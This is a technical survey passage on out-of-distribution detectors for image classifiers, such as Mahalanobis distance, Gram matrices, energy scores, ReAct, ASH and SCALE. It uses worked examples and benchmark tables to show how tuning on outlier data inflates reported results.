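The top-ranked detector in the medical benchmark of Gutbrod and colleagues is the Mahalanobis detector, which Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) introduced in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. At several layers, it measures how far an image's features, the values the network computes on the way to its prediction, lie from the features of each training class. It does not use the softmax output. The class statistics come from training data alone, but the full method also has a perturbation size and a weight for each layer, and Lee and colleagues chose these using outliers.

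### Distance to the nearest class

Let f(x) be the feature vector that enters the network's last layer. For each class k, the detector stores the mean μₖ of f(x) over that class's training images. It also stores one covariance matrix C, shared by all classes. With n training images and yᵢ the class of image i,

C = (1/n) Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − μ_yᵢ)(f(xᵢ) − μ_yᵢ)ᵀ

The detection score is the negative squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

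M(x) = −minₖ (f(x) − μₖ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (f(x) − μₖ)

Take a network with two features and two training images per class. The dogs have features (2, 2) and (−2, −2), so their mean is (0, 0). The trucks have features (9, −1) and (7, 1), so their mean is (8, 0). The four deviations from the class means are (2, 2), (−2, −2), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Each coordinate has an average square of (4 + 4 + 1 + 1)/4 = 2.5, and the average product of the two coordinates is (4 + 4 − 1 − 1)/4 = 1.5. C therefore has 2.5 on its diagonal and 1.5 off it, and its determinant is 4. For a deviation (u, v) from a class mean, the squared distance is

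D² = (2.5u² − 3uv + 2.5v²)/4

| Features of new image | Ordinary distance to dog mean | D² to dog mean | D² to truck mean | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 4.24 | 4.5 | 32.5 | −4.5 |
| (2, −2) | 2.83 | 8 | 16 | −8 |

The point (3, 3) is farther from the dogs by ordinary distance, but (2, −2) is farther by Mahalanobis distance, because the training features vary more along the diagonal on which both features rise together (variance 4) than across it (variance 1). *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) writes the distance as a sum, over such directions, of the squared deviation divided by the variance, so directions with little variance get the most weight. The example also shows a drawback of sharing C. The dogs vary only along the diagonal and the trucks only across it, but the detector applies the average of the two patterns to both classes.

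Lee and colleagues motivate the distance by linking it to the softmax. If each class's features follow a Gaussian distribution and all classes share the same covariance, the quadratic terms cancel and the class probabilities are a softmax over linear functions of the features. Other distributions also give this form, so the features of a trained softmax classifier need not be Gaussian, and Lee and colleagues claim only that they might be. As a check, they used this distance to assign each image to its nearest class and matched the softmax layer's accuracy.

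### From one layer to several

The full method repeats the calculation at the end of each block of the network. At layer ℓ, it works as follows.

1. Average each channel of the layer over all positions in the image, which leaves one number per channel.
2. Find the nearest class, using means and a covariance matrix computed for that layer.
3. Shift every pixel by ε in the direction that reduces the distance to that class.
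4. Run the shifted image through the network and compute its score M_ℓ.

The final score is the weighted sum Σ_ℓ α_ℓ M_ℓ(x). The pixel shift is ODIN's perturbation, except that it aims to raise a different score. Its direction differs between layers, so each layer needs its own backward pass and extra forward pass.

Lee and colleagues added the earlier layers because these often detected outliers better than the last layer. In a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, they did better on scenes from LSUN and on Tiny ImageNet.

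### Fitting the layer weights

Lee and colleagues fitted the weights by logistic regression, which models the probability that an image is in-distribution as

P(in-distribution | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b − Σ_ℓ α_ℓ M_ℓ(x)))

For each pair of in-distribution and outlier datasets, they took 1,000 images from each dataset, labelled them by source, and fitted b and the weights to predict the labels. They chose ε using the same images. A layer that does not help separate the two sources gets a weight near zero.

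Fitting layer weights by regression takes more information from the outliers than choosing a temperature does. Choosing one of ten temperatures takes at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. Layer weights can take any value, including negative ones, and with four layers, three ratios between the weights are free, since multiplying all of them by the same positive number leaves the ranking unchanged. The regression is in effect a small classifier trained to tell one image collection from another, so it can use any difference between them in camera or file processing.

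A detector that combines layers using weights fitted on one kind of outlier can miss another kind. Suppose in-distribution images score about −60 at both an early and a late layer. Outliers processed by different software score −100 at the early layer and −60 at the late one, while normally processed photographs of an unfamiliar class score −60 and −100. Fitting on the first kind of outlier puts all the weight on the early layer, so the detector gives the unfamiliar class the same score as in-distribution images. With real networks, *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) found that the fitted weights changed with the outlier dataset. Some implementations, including the one in *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026), fit the weights on adversarial examples instead of real outliers.

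### How much each adjustment added

Lee and colleagues measured each adjustment separately for one pairing, a 34-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 with SVHN house numbers as outliers.

| Detector | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 67.5% | 89.9% |
| ODIN | 13.5% | 96.7% |
| Mahalanobis, last features only | 45.5% | 93.9% |
| … with perturbation | 7.7% | 98.3% |
| … with several layers | 8.6% | 98.4% |
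| … with both | 3.6% | 99.1% |

The plain distance, which uses no outliers, had an FPR95 22 points lower than the softmax baseline but did much worse than ODIN. The detector beat ODIN only with at least one of two adjustments that Lee and colleagues had tuned on SVHN images. Either adjustment alone brought most of the gain, so their effects overlap considerably.

With both, the detector beat ODIN in all 18 combinations of network, training data and outliers. In the best-known case, a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on LSUN, it reduced FPR95 from ODIN's 58.8% to 8.6%.

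### Equal weights

*Generalized ODIN* ran the Mahalanobis detector without outlier data for tuning, giving every layer the same weight and choosing ε from in-distribution data. The table compares the resulting FPR95 with the tuned results of Lee and colleagues.

| Network and training data | SVHN: tuned → equal | Tiny ImageNet, resized: tuned → equal | LSUN, resized: tuned → equal |
|---|---|---|---|
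| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 9.2% → 9.4% | 5.0% → 9.1% | 2.8% → 8.3% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 17.5% → 56.7% | 13.4% → 18.0% | 8.6% → 17.4% |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-10 | 3.6% → 53.8% | 2.9% → 14.9% | 1.1% → 12.6% |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-100 | 8.1% → 74.3% | 9.1% → 17.4% | 9.1% → 18.2% |

On the resized photographs, the detector without outlier tuning still accepted fewer than one in five outliers. On SVHN it dropped by about 40 to 66 points in three of the four cases. The two papers trained their networks separately and chose ε differently, so the weights may not explain the whole drop.

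Equal weights also favour some layers over others. If the features were Gaussian, the squared distance from an image to its own class mean would have a standard deviation of √(2d) at a layer with d channels. This standard deviation would be 32 for 512 channels and about 11 for 64, so the wider layer would affect the sum about three times as much.

The detector did much worse on DomainNet, a collection of larger images in several styles. *Generalized ODIN* trained a ResNet-34 on real photographs of 173 classes and used those of the other 172 as outliers. The Mahalanobis detector with equal weights had an AUROC of 53.6%, close to guessing, against 75.1% for the maximum-softmax baseline. On sketches of the 173 known classes it scored 59.5%, against 75.5% for the baseline, although it detected random noise almost perfectly. The paper did not try fitted weights on DomainNet, so equal weighting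 is only one possible cause of the poor results.

### What the early layers detect

The Gram detector of Sastry and Oore also avoids fitting weights on outliers. For each pair of channels in a layer, it multiplies their activations position by position and adds up the products to get an entry in the Gram matrix. If two channels have activations (1, 0, 2) and (2, 1, 0) at three positions, their entry is 2 + 0 + 0 = 2. The entries record which patterns occur together, and the detector scores how unusual they are across layers compared with the training data. According to *What Matters for Out-of-Distribution Detectors using Pre-trained CNN?* (Kim, Lee and Chung, 2022), the detector has no parameter that needs adjusting.

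They tested it with the Mahalanobis detector on the usual resized LSUN images and on a version that another group had resized more carefully. The table shows AUROC for a network trained on CIFAR-100.

| Detector | LSUN, usual resizing | LSUN, careful resizing |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 82.3% | 73.1% |
| ODIN | 92.2% | 74.0% |
| Mahalanobis | 98.6% | 67.7% |
| Gram | 99.5% | 64.6% |

Both layer-combining detectors went from far ahead of the softmax baseline to behind it. Kim and colleagues conclude that existing detectors rely more on image statistics such as smoothness than on what an image shows. This casts doubt on Lee and colleagues' results on LSUN and Tiny ImageNet, because they used the usual resized sets. Fitted weights are not the only source of the problem, since the Gram detector has none and its performance fell the most.

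The medical benchmark shows the same sensitivity. The Mahalanobis detector averaged an AUROC of 96.1% on near outliers when it used several layers, against 78.6% when it used only the last features. Gutbrod and colleagues had tuned the multi-layer version on validation images from the same near-outlier datasets used for the test, and they mark its result as potentially misleading. In the tumour-cell task, it separated cells from another species almost perfectly when the scanner and laboratory also differed, but it did far worse on another human cell type imaged with the same scanner at the same institution. Its success therefore seems to depend heavily on changes in colour, edges and texture, which early layers encode. Detecting a new scanner can be useful in a hospital, as Gutbrod and colleagues argue, but it is a different task from recognising an unknown disease.

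### Distances without fitted layer weights

Relative Mahalanobis distance changes the score without adding layers. It fits one more Gaussian to the features of all training images, ignoring their classes, and subtracts the squared distance to that Gaussian's mean from the squared distance to each class mean. In the two-feature example, the overall mean is (4, 0), and its squared distance is 4.05 from (3, 3) and 1.64 from (2, −2). Subtracting these from the squared distances to the dog class, 4.5 and 8, leaves 0.45 and 6.36. Little remains for the image at (3, 3) because it is about as unusual for the training data as a whole as it is for dogs. Fitting the extra Gaussian requires only training data.

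Nearest-neighbour detection does not assume that the features are Gaussian. It stores the training feature vectors and scores an image by the distance from its own feature vector to the k-th closest stored one. Suppose a class has a single feature with training values −3.1, −3, −2.9, 2.9, 3 and 3.1. An outlier at 0 is at the class mean, so its Mahalanobis distance is zero, but its nearest training value is 2.9 away. The method still needs a value for k. Storing the training features also takes memory and, as Zhang and colleagues point out, exposes the training data to privacy attacks.

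The OpenOOD v1.5 benchmark of Zhang and colleagues covers all these detectors. The table gives AUROC for near and far outliers.

| Detector | CIFAR-10: near / far | ImageNet-200: near / far | ImageNet-1K: near / far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 88.0% / 90.7% | 83.3% / 90.1% | 76.0% / 85.2% |
| Mahalanobis, last features | 84.2% / 89.7% | 61.9% / 74.7% | 55.4% / 74.3% |
| Mahalanobis, several layers | 60.4% / 73.9% | 54.3% / 69.3% | 49.7% / 67.5% |
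| Gram | 58.7% / 71.7% | 67.7% / 71.2% | 61.7% / 79.7% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 89.8% / 92.2% | 82.6% / 88.1% | 77.0% / 86.4% |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.6% / 93.0% | 81.6% / 93.2% | 71.1% / 90.2% |

Here, the Mahalanobis detector did worse with several layers than with one in every column, the opposite of the medical result. The near outliers for CIFAR-10 include CIFAR-100, which comes from the same larger image collection, so the two datasets differ little in the image statistics that early layers detect. Even the one-layer version performed close to chance on ImageNet-1K's near outliers, which suggests that layer weights were not the only cause of the DomainNet failure. Relative Mahalanobis distance recovered almost 22 points there without fitting any layer weights.

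Studies differ on whether nearest neighbours or Mahalanobis distance performs better. *COMBOOD* (2026) found nearest neighbours on the last features more accurate for both near and far outliers. On the medical images, the one-layer Mahalanobis detector did better, scoring 78.6% on near outliers against 71.6% for nearest neighbours.

### Mahalanobis scores in 2026

A more recent change, Mahalanobis++, scales every feature vector to length one before computing the distance. According to *MahaVar* (2026), this brings the features closer to the Gaussian assumption. Researchers can combine this scaling with the relative distance, and neither requires outlier data.

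Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, tested 21 detectors on eight classifiers with an unusually hard set of outliers. The outliers were 655 images they found in ImageNet's own validation set that show something outside its 1,000 classes, such as a fish called a Denison barb labeled "electric ray". These images were collected through the same process as the in-distribution data, so detectors have fewer differences in image statistics to use. A Mahalanobis-type score had the lowest FPR95 on six of the eight classifiers.

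| Detector | Average FPR95 |
|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 82.0% |
| Mahalanobis | 78.7% |
| Maximum softmax | 78.4% |
| Largest logit | 73.9% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 73.2% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 72.1% |
| Relative Mahalanobis++ | 70.3% |

The original Mahalanobis distance was no better than the softmax baseline. The relative, normalised version, relative Mahalanobis++, accepted the fewest outliers on average of all 21 detectors, but that was still about 70% of them. Picking the best detector separately for each classifier lowers the average by only 0.6 points, to 69.7%.

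The choice of detector matters more when Rozumnyi and colleagues compare their new images with 14 other outlier sets. For their main classifier, they report the lowest FPR95 among the 21 detectors on each set, and these results come from seven different detectors. They are best cases, because a developer has to pick a detector before the outliers arrive. By this measure, FPR95 is 16.8 points higher on the new images than on the hardest other set. With relative Mahalanobis++ on every set, the gap is 12.0 points.

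## Clipping and pruning activations

Several later detectors adjust the penultimate activations rather than the image. These are the feature values z₁, …, z_d that the last layer turns into logits. The detectors clip the large values, remove the small ones or rescale all of them, then recompute the logits. This needs no gradients, and it takes almost no extra time because only the last layer has to run again. Researchers usually use the energy score of the new logits as the detection score.

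### The energy score

The energy score, which Weitang Liu and colleagues introduced in 2020, is the log-sum-exp of the logits:

E(x) = T · log Σₖ exp(fₖ(x)/T)

Researchers usually fix T at 1, which leaves nothing to tune. The energy score then equals the top logit minus the logarithm of the maximum softmax probability. Logits of 6, 5 and 0 give an energy score of 6.32 and a maximum softmax probability of 0.73. Adding 4 to each logit raises the energy score to 10.32 but doesn't change the probability. The energy score therefore reflects the overall size of the logits, which the softmax discards.

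Whether that information helps depends on the network. *Anti-Coherence Regularized Absolute Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Kim, Yoon and Jin, 2026) compared detectors on ImageNet classifiers, averaging results over five outlier datasets. With a ResNet-50, the energy score had an AUROC of 83.7%, above the maximum-softmax baseline's 81.2%. With ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, the energy score's AUROC was 72.1%, below the baseline's 80.6%.

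### ReAct and ASH on one example

ReAct clips every activation at a value τ:

ReAct(z)ᵢ = min(zᵢ, τ)

Clipping is based on the observation that outliers tend to produce unusually large activations in a few units. It limits how much those units can add to a logit.

ASH works from the other end and removes the small activations. The variant ASH-S has three steps.

1. Find the p-th percentile of the image's own activations and set everything below it to zero.
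2. Divide the sum of all the original activations by the sum of those that remain. Call this ratio r.
3. Multiply the remaining activations by exp(r).

Another variant, ASH-B, sets the remaining activations to one shared constant. SCALE, a successor to ASH, computes the same ratio r but multiplies every activation by exp(r) without removing any.

Suppose a network has five activations and two classes. The logit of the predicted class is the sum of the activations, and the other logit is 0, so the energy score is almost exactly that sum. An in-distribution image has activations 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3, and an outlier has activations 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 1 and 8. ReAct clips activations at 3, and ASH keeps the two largest.

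| Adjustment | In-distribution score | Outlier score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 |
| ReAct | 10 | 5 |
| ASH-S, pruning step only | 5.5 | 9 |
| ASH-S, complete | 33.9 | 27.3 |
| SCALE | 61.6 | 30.4 |

ReAct replaces the outlier's 8 with a 3 and leaves the in-distribution image unchanged. In ASH, r is 10/5.5 = 1.82 for the in-distribution image and 10/9 = 1.11 for the outlier, because most of the outlier's total comes from one unit. The factors exp(r) are 6.16 and 3.04. Pruning alone would have given the outlier the higher score, so the correct ranking here is due entirely to the rescaling. The SCALE paper reports the same conclusion for real networks, where pruning made detection worse.

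On the ResNet-50 that Kim, Yoon and Jin tested, these adjustments lowered FPR95 from 64.9% for the plain energy score to 50.7% with ReAct, 40.2% with ASH-S and 39.0% with SCALE.

### VRA and PLF

Mondal and colleagues use a three-parameter version of VRA, which sets activations below α to zero, adds γ to those between α and β, and replaces those above β with β. With α and γ at zero, it does the same as ReAct on a network whose activations are never negative. In the example, α = 0.6, β = 3 and γ = 0.5 give the in-distribution image a score of 12.5 and the outlier 4.5, a wider gap than with ReAct. Kim, Yoon and Jin use a version without γ.

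The piecewise linear family (PLF) generalises this to any function made of three straight segments. Its seven parameters are the two points where the segments meet, two slopes and three heights. Mondal and colleagues let one slope range from −5 to 5. When that slope is negative, the function can map a large activation to a smaller value than a medium one.

### Who chooses the percentile

Descriptions of ReAct often don't distinguish choosing a percentile from computing the clipping value τ, although the two need different data. Once a developer has chosen a percentile, such as the 90th, they can compute τ from the activations on training images. They can also use those images to see how many activations would be clipped at the 90th, 95th or 99th percentile, but not to tell which percentile separates outliers best.

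In the toy example, clipping at 8 leaves the two images tied, clipping at 3 separates their scores by 5 points, and clipping at 1 separates them by only 2. Clipping at 3 doesn't help with a different outlier that has five activations of 2 and also starts with a score of 10. This outlier stays tied with the in-distribution image, and clipping at 1.5 gives it the higher score, 7.5 to 7.

ASH and SCALE take their thresholds from each image's activations, so they don't need the training data. Kim, Yoon and Jin class them, along with their own detector, as "training-free". But they chose the percentiles for all these methods by AUROC on OpenOOD's validation sets, which include outliers. Mondal and colleagues note that the outliers for ImageNet come from OpenImage-O, a photograph collection that also supplies one of the test sets. They also say that the original ReAct and VRA papers used Gaussian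 noise images instead of real outliers to choose parameters for ImageNet.

Recent searches cover similar ranges. Kim, Yoon and Jin tried percentiles from 65 to 95 in steps of 5 for ASH and SCALE, and 90, 95 and 99 for ReAct. For VRA, they tried 20 pairs of percentiles, with the lower one between 50 and 70 and the upper one between 80 and 99. *One Model, Many Behaviors* tried the same percentiles as Kim, Yoon and Jin for ASH and SCALE, but six values from 70 to 99 for ReAct. Mondal and colleagues searched continuous ranges with Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results so far to choose the next setting.

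The best percentile differed between networks. Kim, Yoon and Jin selected 85 for ASH on the ResNet-50, 95 on a ConvNeXt (a newer convolutional network) and 65 on most of the transformers. On CIFAR-10, they selected the mildest setting in their grid for each method, 99 for ReAct and 65 for ASH and SCALE. The plain energy score still had a higher average AUROC (89.6%) than ReAct (89.3%), SCALE (86.2%) and ASH (85.2%). ReAct at the 100th percentile of the training activations would clip almost nothing, so the grid left out an option close to the plain energy score.

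### Why more parameters can fit the tuning outliers too closely

The more settings a search tries, the more likely it is to pick one that did well by luck. Suppose all settings are equally good, and the AUROC measured on a small tuning set has an independent random error for each setting, with a standard deviation of 1 point. The best result will then be too high by about 1.4 points on average with 7 settings and 1.9 points with 20. Trying five values for each of PLF's seven parameters gives 78,125 settings, and the best result would be about 4.3 points too high. Similar settings have similar errors, so the real figure would be lower, but the search can still pick a lucky setting over a better one.

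More tuning images reduce this problem, but a flexible function can still fit one kind of outlier and miss another, just as fitted layer weights can. PLF can selectively lower the activation values common in the tuning outliers, while ReAct can only lower large values. Mondal and colleagues suggest that this flexibility may cause VRA and PLF to overfit to noise images or adversarial examples.

The table shows AUROC for near and far outliers when the developer tunes on OpenOOD's real outliers. The baseline figures come from Zhang and colleagues, and the others from Mondal and colleagues.

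| Detector | Tuned parameters | CIFAR-10: near / far | CIFAR-100: near / far | ImageNet-200: near / far | ImageNet-1K: near / far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 0 | 88.0% / 90.7% | 80.3% / 77.8% | 83.3% / 90.1% | 76.0% / 85.2% |
| ReAct | 1 | 87.1% / 90.4% | 80.8% / 80.4% | 81.9% / 92.3% | 77.4% / 93.7% |
| ASH | 1 | 75.3% / 78.5% | 78.2% / 80.6% | 82.4% / 93.9% | 78.2% / 95.7% |
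| VRA | 3 | 88.9% / 92.1% | 80.6% / 81.4% | 82.2% / 93.5% | 77.8% / 94.9% |
| PLF | 7 | 89.7% / 92.7% | 80.8% / 80.7% | 82.2% / 93.2% | 76.8% / 95.3% |

The extra parameters helped on CIFAR-10, where PLF did best. Part of the gain may come from having Tiny ImageNet photographs among both the tuning and test outliers. On ImageNet-1K, ASH beat PLF despite having only one parameter. All four methods detected far outliers better than the baseline on the two ImageNet tasks, but they detected near outliers worse than the baseline on ImageNet-200.

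The number of parameters matters less if in-distribution data can determine them. OptFS (2024) divides the range of activations into as many as 100 bins and multiplies the activations in each bin by a separate factor. It calculates these factors from training images, based on how much each bin's activations contribute to the logit of the predicted class, so only the number of bins has to be chosen. In Kim, Yoon and Jin's tests on ten ImageNet networks, OptFS had an average AUROC of 84.7%, compared with 82.1% for ReAct and 67.8% for VRA.

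### Networks with negative activations

A ResNet's penultimate activations are never negative, because the network sets negative values to zero before averaging. Transformers such as ViT and Swin have both positive and negative activations, and some of the methods fail on them. The table shows the AUROCs that Kim, Yoon and Jin report for ImageNet.

| Detector | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|
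| Maximum softmax | 81.2% | 80.6% | 79.3% |
| Energy | 83.7% | 72.1% | 64.2% |
| ReAct | 86.9% | 78.7% | 81.5% |
| VRA | 87.7% | 41.4% | 71.8% |
| ASH-S | 89.5% | 22.9% | 23.6% |
| SCALE | 90.2% | 68.3% | 63.6% |
| SCALE with absolute values | 90.2% | 81.6% | 77.5% |
| Mahalanobis, last features | 66.6% | 86.8% | 86.7% |

On both transformers, ASH-S did far worse than guessing. Tuning on outliers did not prevent this, because no percentile in the grid worked.

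Part of the problem is that positive and negative activations cancel in the ratio r. With activations of 3, 2, −2 and −3, r is 0, although all four are large. Kim, Yoon and Jin fix this by computing r from absolute values, which raised SCALE's AUROC on ViT-B/16 by 13 points, but only to about the level of the softmax baseline. Their full detector also reduces r when many activations count against the predicted class, and it reached 82.9% on ViT-B/16 and 83.3% on Swin-B. They chose its two parameters from 80 combinations using validation outliers.

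The Mahalanobis detector shows the opposite pattern. It was the weakest method in the table on the ResNet-50 and the strongest on both transformers.

### Results on unusually hard outliers

In 2026, Rozumnyi and colleagues collected mislabeled ImageNet photographs that were difficult for every detector, and they describe methods that reshape activations or weights as the weakest group. The table shows FPR95.

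| Detector | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | SwinV2-B | Average of eight networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 85.8% | 78.3% | 78.0% | 78.4% |
| Energy | 88.9% | 74.5% | 73.4% | 73.3% |
| Energy with ReAct | 96.9% | 78.5% | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| SCALE | 86.3% | 70.8% | 93.7% | 76.8% |
| ASH-S | 86.4% | 95.7% | 95.1% | 92.2% |

On average, all three adjustments made the energy score worse. ReAct accepted 97% of the outliers on the ResNet-50. Negative activations cannot explain this result. One possible reason is that these photographs closely resemble the training classes and so do not produce the unusually large activations that ReAct clips. SCALE improved on the energy score for ViT-B/16, unlike in the tests by Kim, Yoon and Jin, which used a differently trained version of that network.

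### Fifty-six ways to train the same network

*One Model, Many Behaviors* isolates the effect of training by comparing 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with different recipes. Some recipes use adversarial examples, some alter or blend the training images, and others use contrastive learning, which teaches a network to give similar features to different views of an image. The test outliers come from eight datasets in four categories: near, far, extreme (such as handwritten digits) and synthetic.

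In an analysis of variance, the category of outlier explained 34% of the variation in AUROC. The pairing of detector and training recipe explained the next largest share, 21%, because a recipe that suited one detector often did not suit another. This was far more than the detector or the recipe explained alone. Without the near outliers, which were hard for every detector, the pairing's share rose to 33%.

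SCALE had the best average rank of the 21 detectors, 5.15, and ASH also ranked near the top. But ReAct, ASH and SCALE all performed at or near their best with the standard training recipe. According to the paper, this suggests they are specialised to it. Blending training images with techniques such as MixUp and CutMix makes the features more compressed and sparse, which changes the activation patterns these methods rely on. The Gram detector lost only 1.7 points of AUROC on average when the recipe changed.

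The detectors' average AUROC rose with the classifier's accuracy up to the standard recipe's 76.2%, then declined slightly at higher accuracies. The decline was pronounced for ReAct and SCALE and negligible for Gram.

These results already benefit from outlier data, because the paper retuned the detectors for each network on a validation set that contained outliers. It did this because the usual default parameters come from the standard recipe and could have biased the comparison. For networks trained with strong regularisation, the paper recommends detectors based on distances or feature statistics, such as nearest neighbours, Gram and relative Mahalanobis distance. Of these three, only nearest neighbours had a parameter to tune in the paper's experiments.

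## Measuring how much a result depends on the tuning outliers

A developer with two or more outlier datasets can measure how much a detector's result depends on which one is used for tuning. With two datasets, A and B, the check has three steps.

1. Divide each dataset, and the held-out in-distribution data, into a tuning part and a test part.
2. Tune the detector on A's tuning part and measure it on B's test part.
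3. Tune the detector again on B's tuning part and measure it on the same test part of B.

The test images are the same both times, so any difference between the two results comes from tuning on B. The developer should also run those images through a detector with nothing to tune, such as the maximum-softmax baseline, to see how much of the tuned detector's advantage remains when the outliers come from a new source.

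### ODIN tuned on one dataset and tested on another

Liang and colleagues ran this check on ODIN. They tuned T and ε on 1,000 images from one outlier dataset and measured FPR95 on the test images of every dataset. In their tables, each row is a test set and each column is a tuning set. Two columns are labeled cropped LSUN, but the second must be resized LSUN.

The table below summarizes the results for photographs. Both networks were trained on CIFAR-10. The last column covers every tuning set, including noise images, except the test source and cropped LSUN.

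| Network | Test outliers | Maximum softmax | Tuned on the test source | Tuned on cropped LSUN | Tuned on other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | Tiny ImageNet, cropped | 34.7% | 4.3% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| DenseNet | Tiny ImageNet, resized | 40.7% | 7.5% | 14.9% | 7.5% |
| DenseNet | LSUN, cropped | 39.3% | 8.1% | 8.1% | 13.8% |
| DenseNet | LSUN, resized | 33.6% | 4.8% | 10.4% | 4.8% |
| DenseNet | iSUN | 37.2% | 6.3% | 12.6% | 6.3% |
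| Wide ResNet | Tiny ImageNet, cropped | 38.9% | 23.4% | 27.1% | 23.4–26.5% |
| Wide ResNet | Tiny ImageNet, resized | 45.6% | 25.5% | 32.9% | 25.5–27.9% |
| Wide ResNet | LSUN, cropped | 35.0% | 21.8% | 21.8% | 28.1–31.3% |
| Wide ResNet | LSUN, resized | 35.0% | 17.6% | 25.6% | 18.0–19.1% |
| Wide ResNet | iSUN | 40.6% | 21.3% | 28.9% | 21.7–22.8% |

Liang and colleagues base their view that the choice of tuning outliers is unimportant on these tables. But the DenseNet rows compare only two settings of the detector. For six of the seven tuning sets, the search picked the same parameters, T = 1000 and ε = 0.0014, so the results were identical. For cropped LSUN, it picked ε = 0, which switches the perturbation off.

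Different settings produced different results. Tuning on cropped LSUN roughly doubled ODIN's FPR95 on resized Tiny ImageNet, from 7.5% to 14.9%. The baseline's FPR95 was 40.7%, so ODIN kept 78% of its improvement over the baseline.

The Wide ResNet is a harder test because its tuning sets led to several different values of ε. On cropped LSUN, ODIN lowered FPR95 from 35.0% to 21.8% when tuned on that dataset, but only to 31.3% when tuned on resized Tiny ImageNet, a loss of about 72% of the improvement. Still, no tuning set made ODIN worse than the baseline on any test set.

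These results cover only CIFAR-10. With CIFAR-100, the DenseNet's best settings varied more from one outlier dataset to another, so the choice of tuning set could easily matter more there.

### OD-test and the third dataset

Shafaei and colleagues designed an evaluation, OD-test, in which tuning and test outliers must come from different datasets. Using three datasets at a time, they train the detector on a source dataset, tune its threshold and other parameters to separate that source from a second dataset of outliers, and test how well it separates the source from the third. The score is accuracy on an equal mix of in-distribution inputs and outliers, so guessing gets 50%.

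They repeated this for every compatible combination of seven image datasets and two kinds of noise. The images ranged from handwritten digits with 784 pixel values to photographs with 27,648. They tested each method on 308 combinations of three datasets, and on 46 pairs in which the tuning and test outliers came from the same source. In total, they ran more than 10,000 experiments.

The clearest failure was a neural network trained directly to tell the source dataset from the tuning outliers. It was almost perfect on new images from those two datasets but averaged 68% accuracy when the outliers came from a third dataset. Methods with more freedom to fit the tuning outliers generally lost the most accuracy when the third dataset was introduced.

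ODIN did best on the larger images, where the methods' average accuracies ranged from about 60% to 78%. A simple detector that compares an image's pixels with those of its nearest training images was competitive on small images, and the number of neighbours it used made no significant difference on average. ODIN and the maximum-softmax detector worked better on average with a VGG network than with a ResNet, although the ResNets classified images more accurately.

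OD-test's accuracy figures also include errors caused by a badly placed threshold. ODIN's cross-tuning tables exclude these errors because ODIN sets the threshold from in-distribution data. Suppose five in-distribution inputs score 0.99, 0.97, 0.89, 0.85 and 0.60, and the tuning outliers score 0.90, 0.55, 0.50, 0.45 and 0.30. A threshold of 0.58 classifies nine of the ten correctly. If the test outliers score 0.80, 0.75, 0.70, 0.65 and 0.40, the same threshold classifies only six correctly, while a threshold of 0.82 would classify nine correctly. AUROC falls only from 88% to 84%. A large drop in OD-test accuracy can therefore come from a misplaced threshold as well as from a score that ranks the new outliers badly.

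### Rankings that change with the tuning set

If the choice of tuning set affects some detectors more than others, it can change which detector performs best. Mondal and colleagues tuned several leading detectors on different outlier datasets from the OpenOOD benchmark. For each test dataset, they plotted the mean and standard deviation of FPR95 across the tuning sets. With both a DenseNet-101 and a ResNet-18, the results varied enough to change the detectors' ranking.

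Suppose one detector has an FPR95 of 30%, 40% or 50%, depending on which of three datasets the developer tunes it on, and another has 38% with all three. The first detector is better with one tuning set and worse with the other two. A paper that uses a single tuning set reports only one of these outcomes, so readers can't tell from its results table that a different tuning set could change the ranking.

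A poor tuning set could make every detector worse by a similar amount, so results can vary widely between tuning sets without changing the detectors' order. To check this, a reader needs each detector's result for each tuning set, because means and standard deviations don't show which results came from the same set.

### Fitting a detector to a dataset's identity

Lee and Kang (2026) give the most detailed measurement in *Dataset identity, not novelty*. They argue that testing on new images from the tuning source rules out memorisation of the tuning images, but the detector may still have learned to recognise the dataset itself. Such a detector would pass the usual test and then fail on outliers from any other source.

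Each detector was fitted in two ways and tested on the same half of an outlier dataset. The first fit used the other half of that dataset, and the second used halves of all the remaining outlier datasets. The difference in AUROC between the two, averaged over the outlier datasets, is called the inflation.

For ImageNet, Lee and Kang used 11 publicly available networks and five outlier datasets. For CIFAR-100, they trained six network designs three times each and used six outlier datasets. They also introduced VarRatio, a score that needs no outliers, as a starting point. It uses the Mahalanobis distances from an image to all the training classes. Outliers tend to be far from even the nearest class, and their distances tend to vary less from class to class. VarRatio is the logarithm of the nearest distance minus the logarithm of the variance of the distances, and it has nothing to tune.

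The fits ranged from a single constant to a small neural network. The constant, α, comes from the *MahaVar* detector, which subtracts α times the variance from the nearest distance. Other fits combined 13 summary scores, such as the nearest distance, the energy score and the gap between the top two logits. The most flexible fits used the whole vector of last-layer features. In the table, the first AUROC in each pair is from fitting on the test source, and the second is from holding that source out of the fit.

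| What the detector fits | ImageNet | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (VarRatio) | 89.13% → 89.13% | 80.84% → 80.84% |
| One constant | 89.91% → 89.39% | 82.28% → 80.75% |
| Linear weights on 13 summary scores | 92.09% → 90.15% | 85.23% → 80.42% |
| Neural network on 13 summary scores | 93.37% → 89.84% | 87.62% → 79.77% |
| Linear weights on all features | 98.91% → 91.65% | 94.51% → 74.70% |

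On ImageNet, linear weights on the features appeared to improve on VarRatio by 9.8 points, but holding out the test source reduced the gain to 2.5 points. On CIFAR-100, holding it out turned an apparent gain of 13.7 points into a loss of 6.1, so a developer would have done better there without fitting anything.

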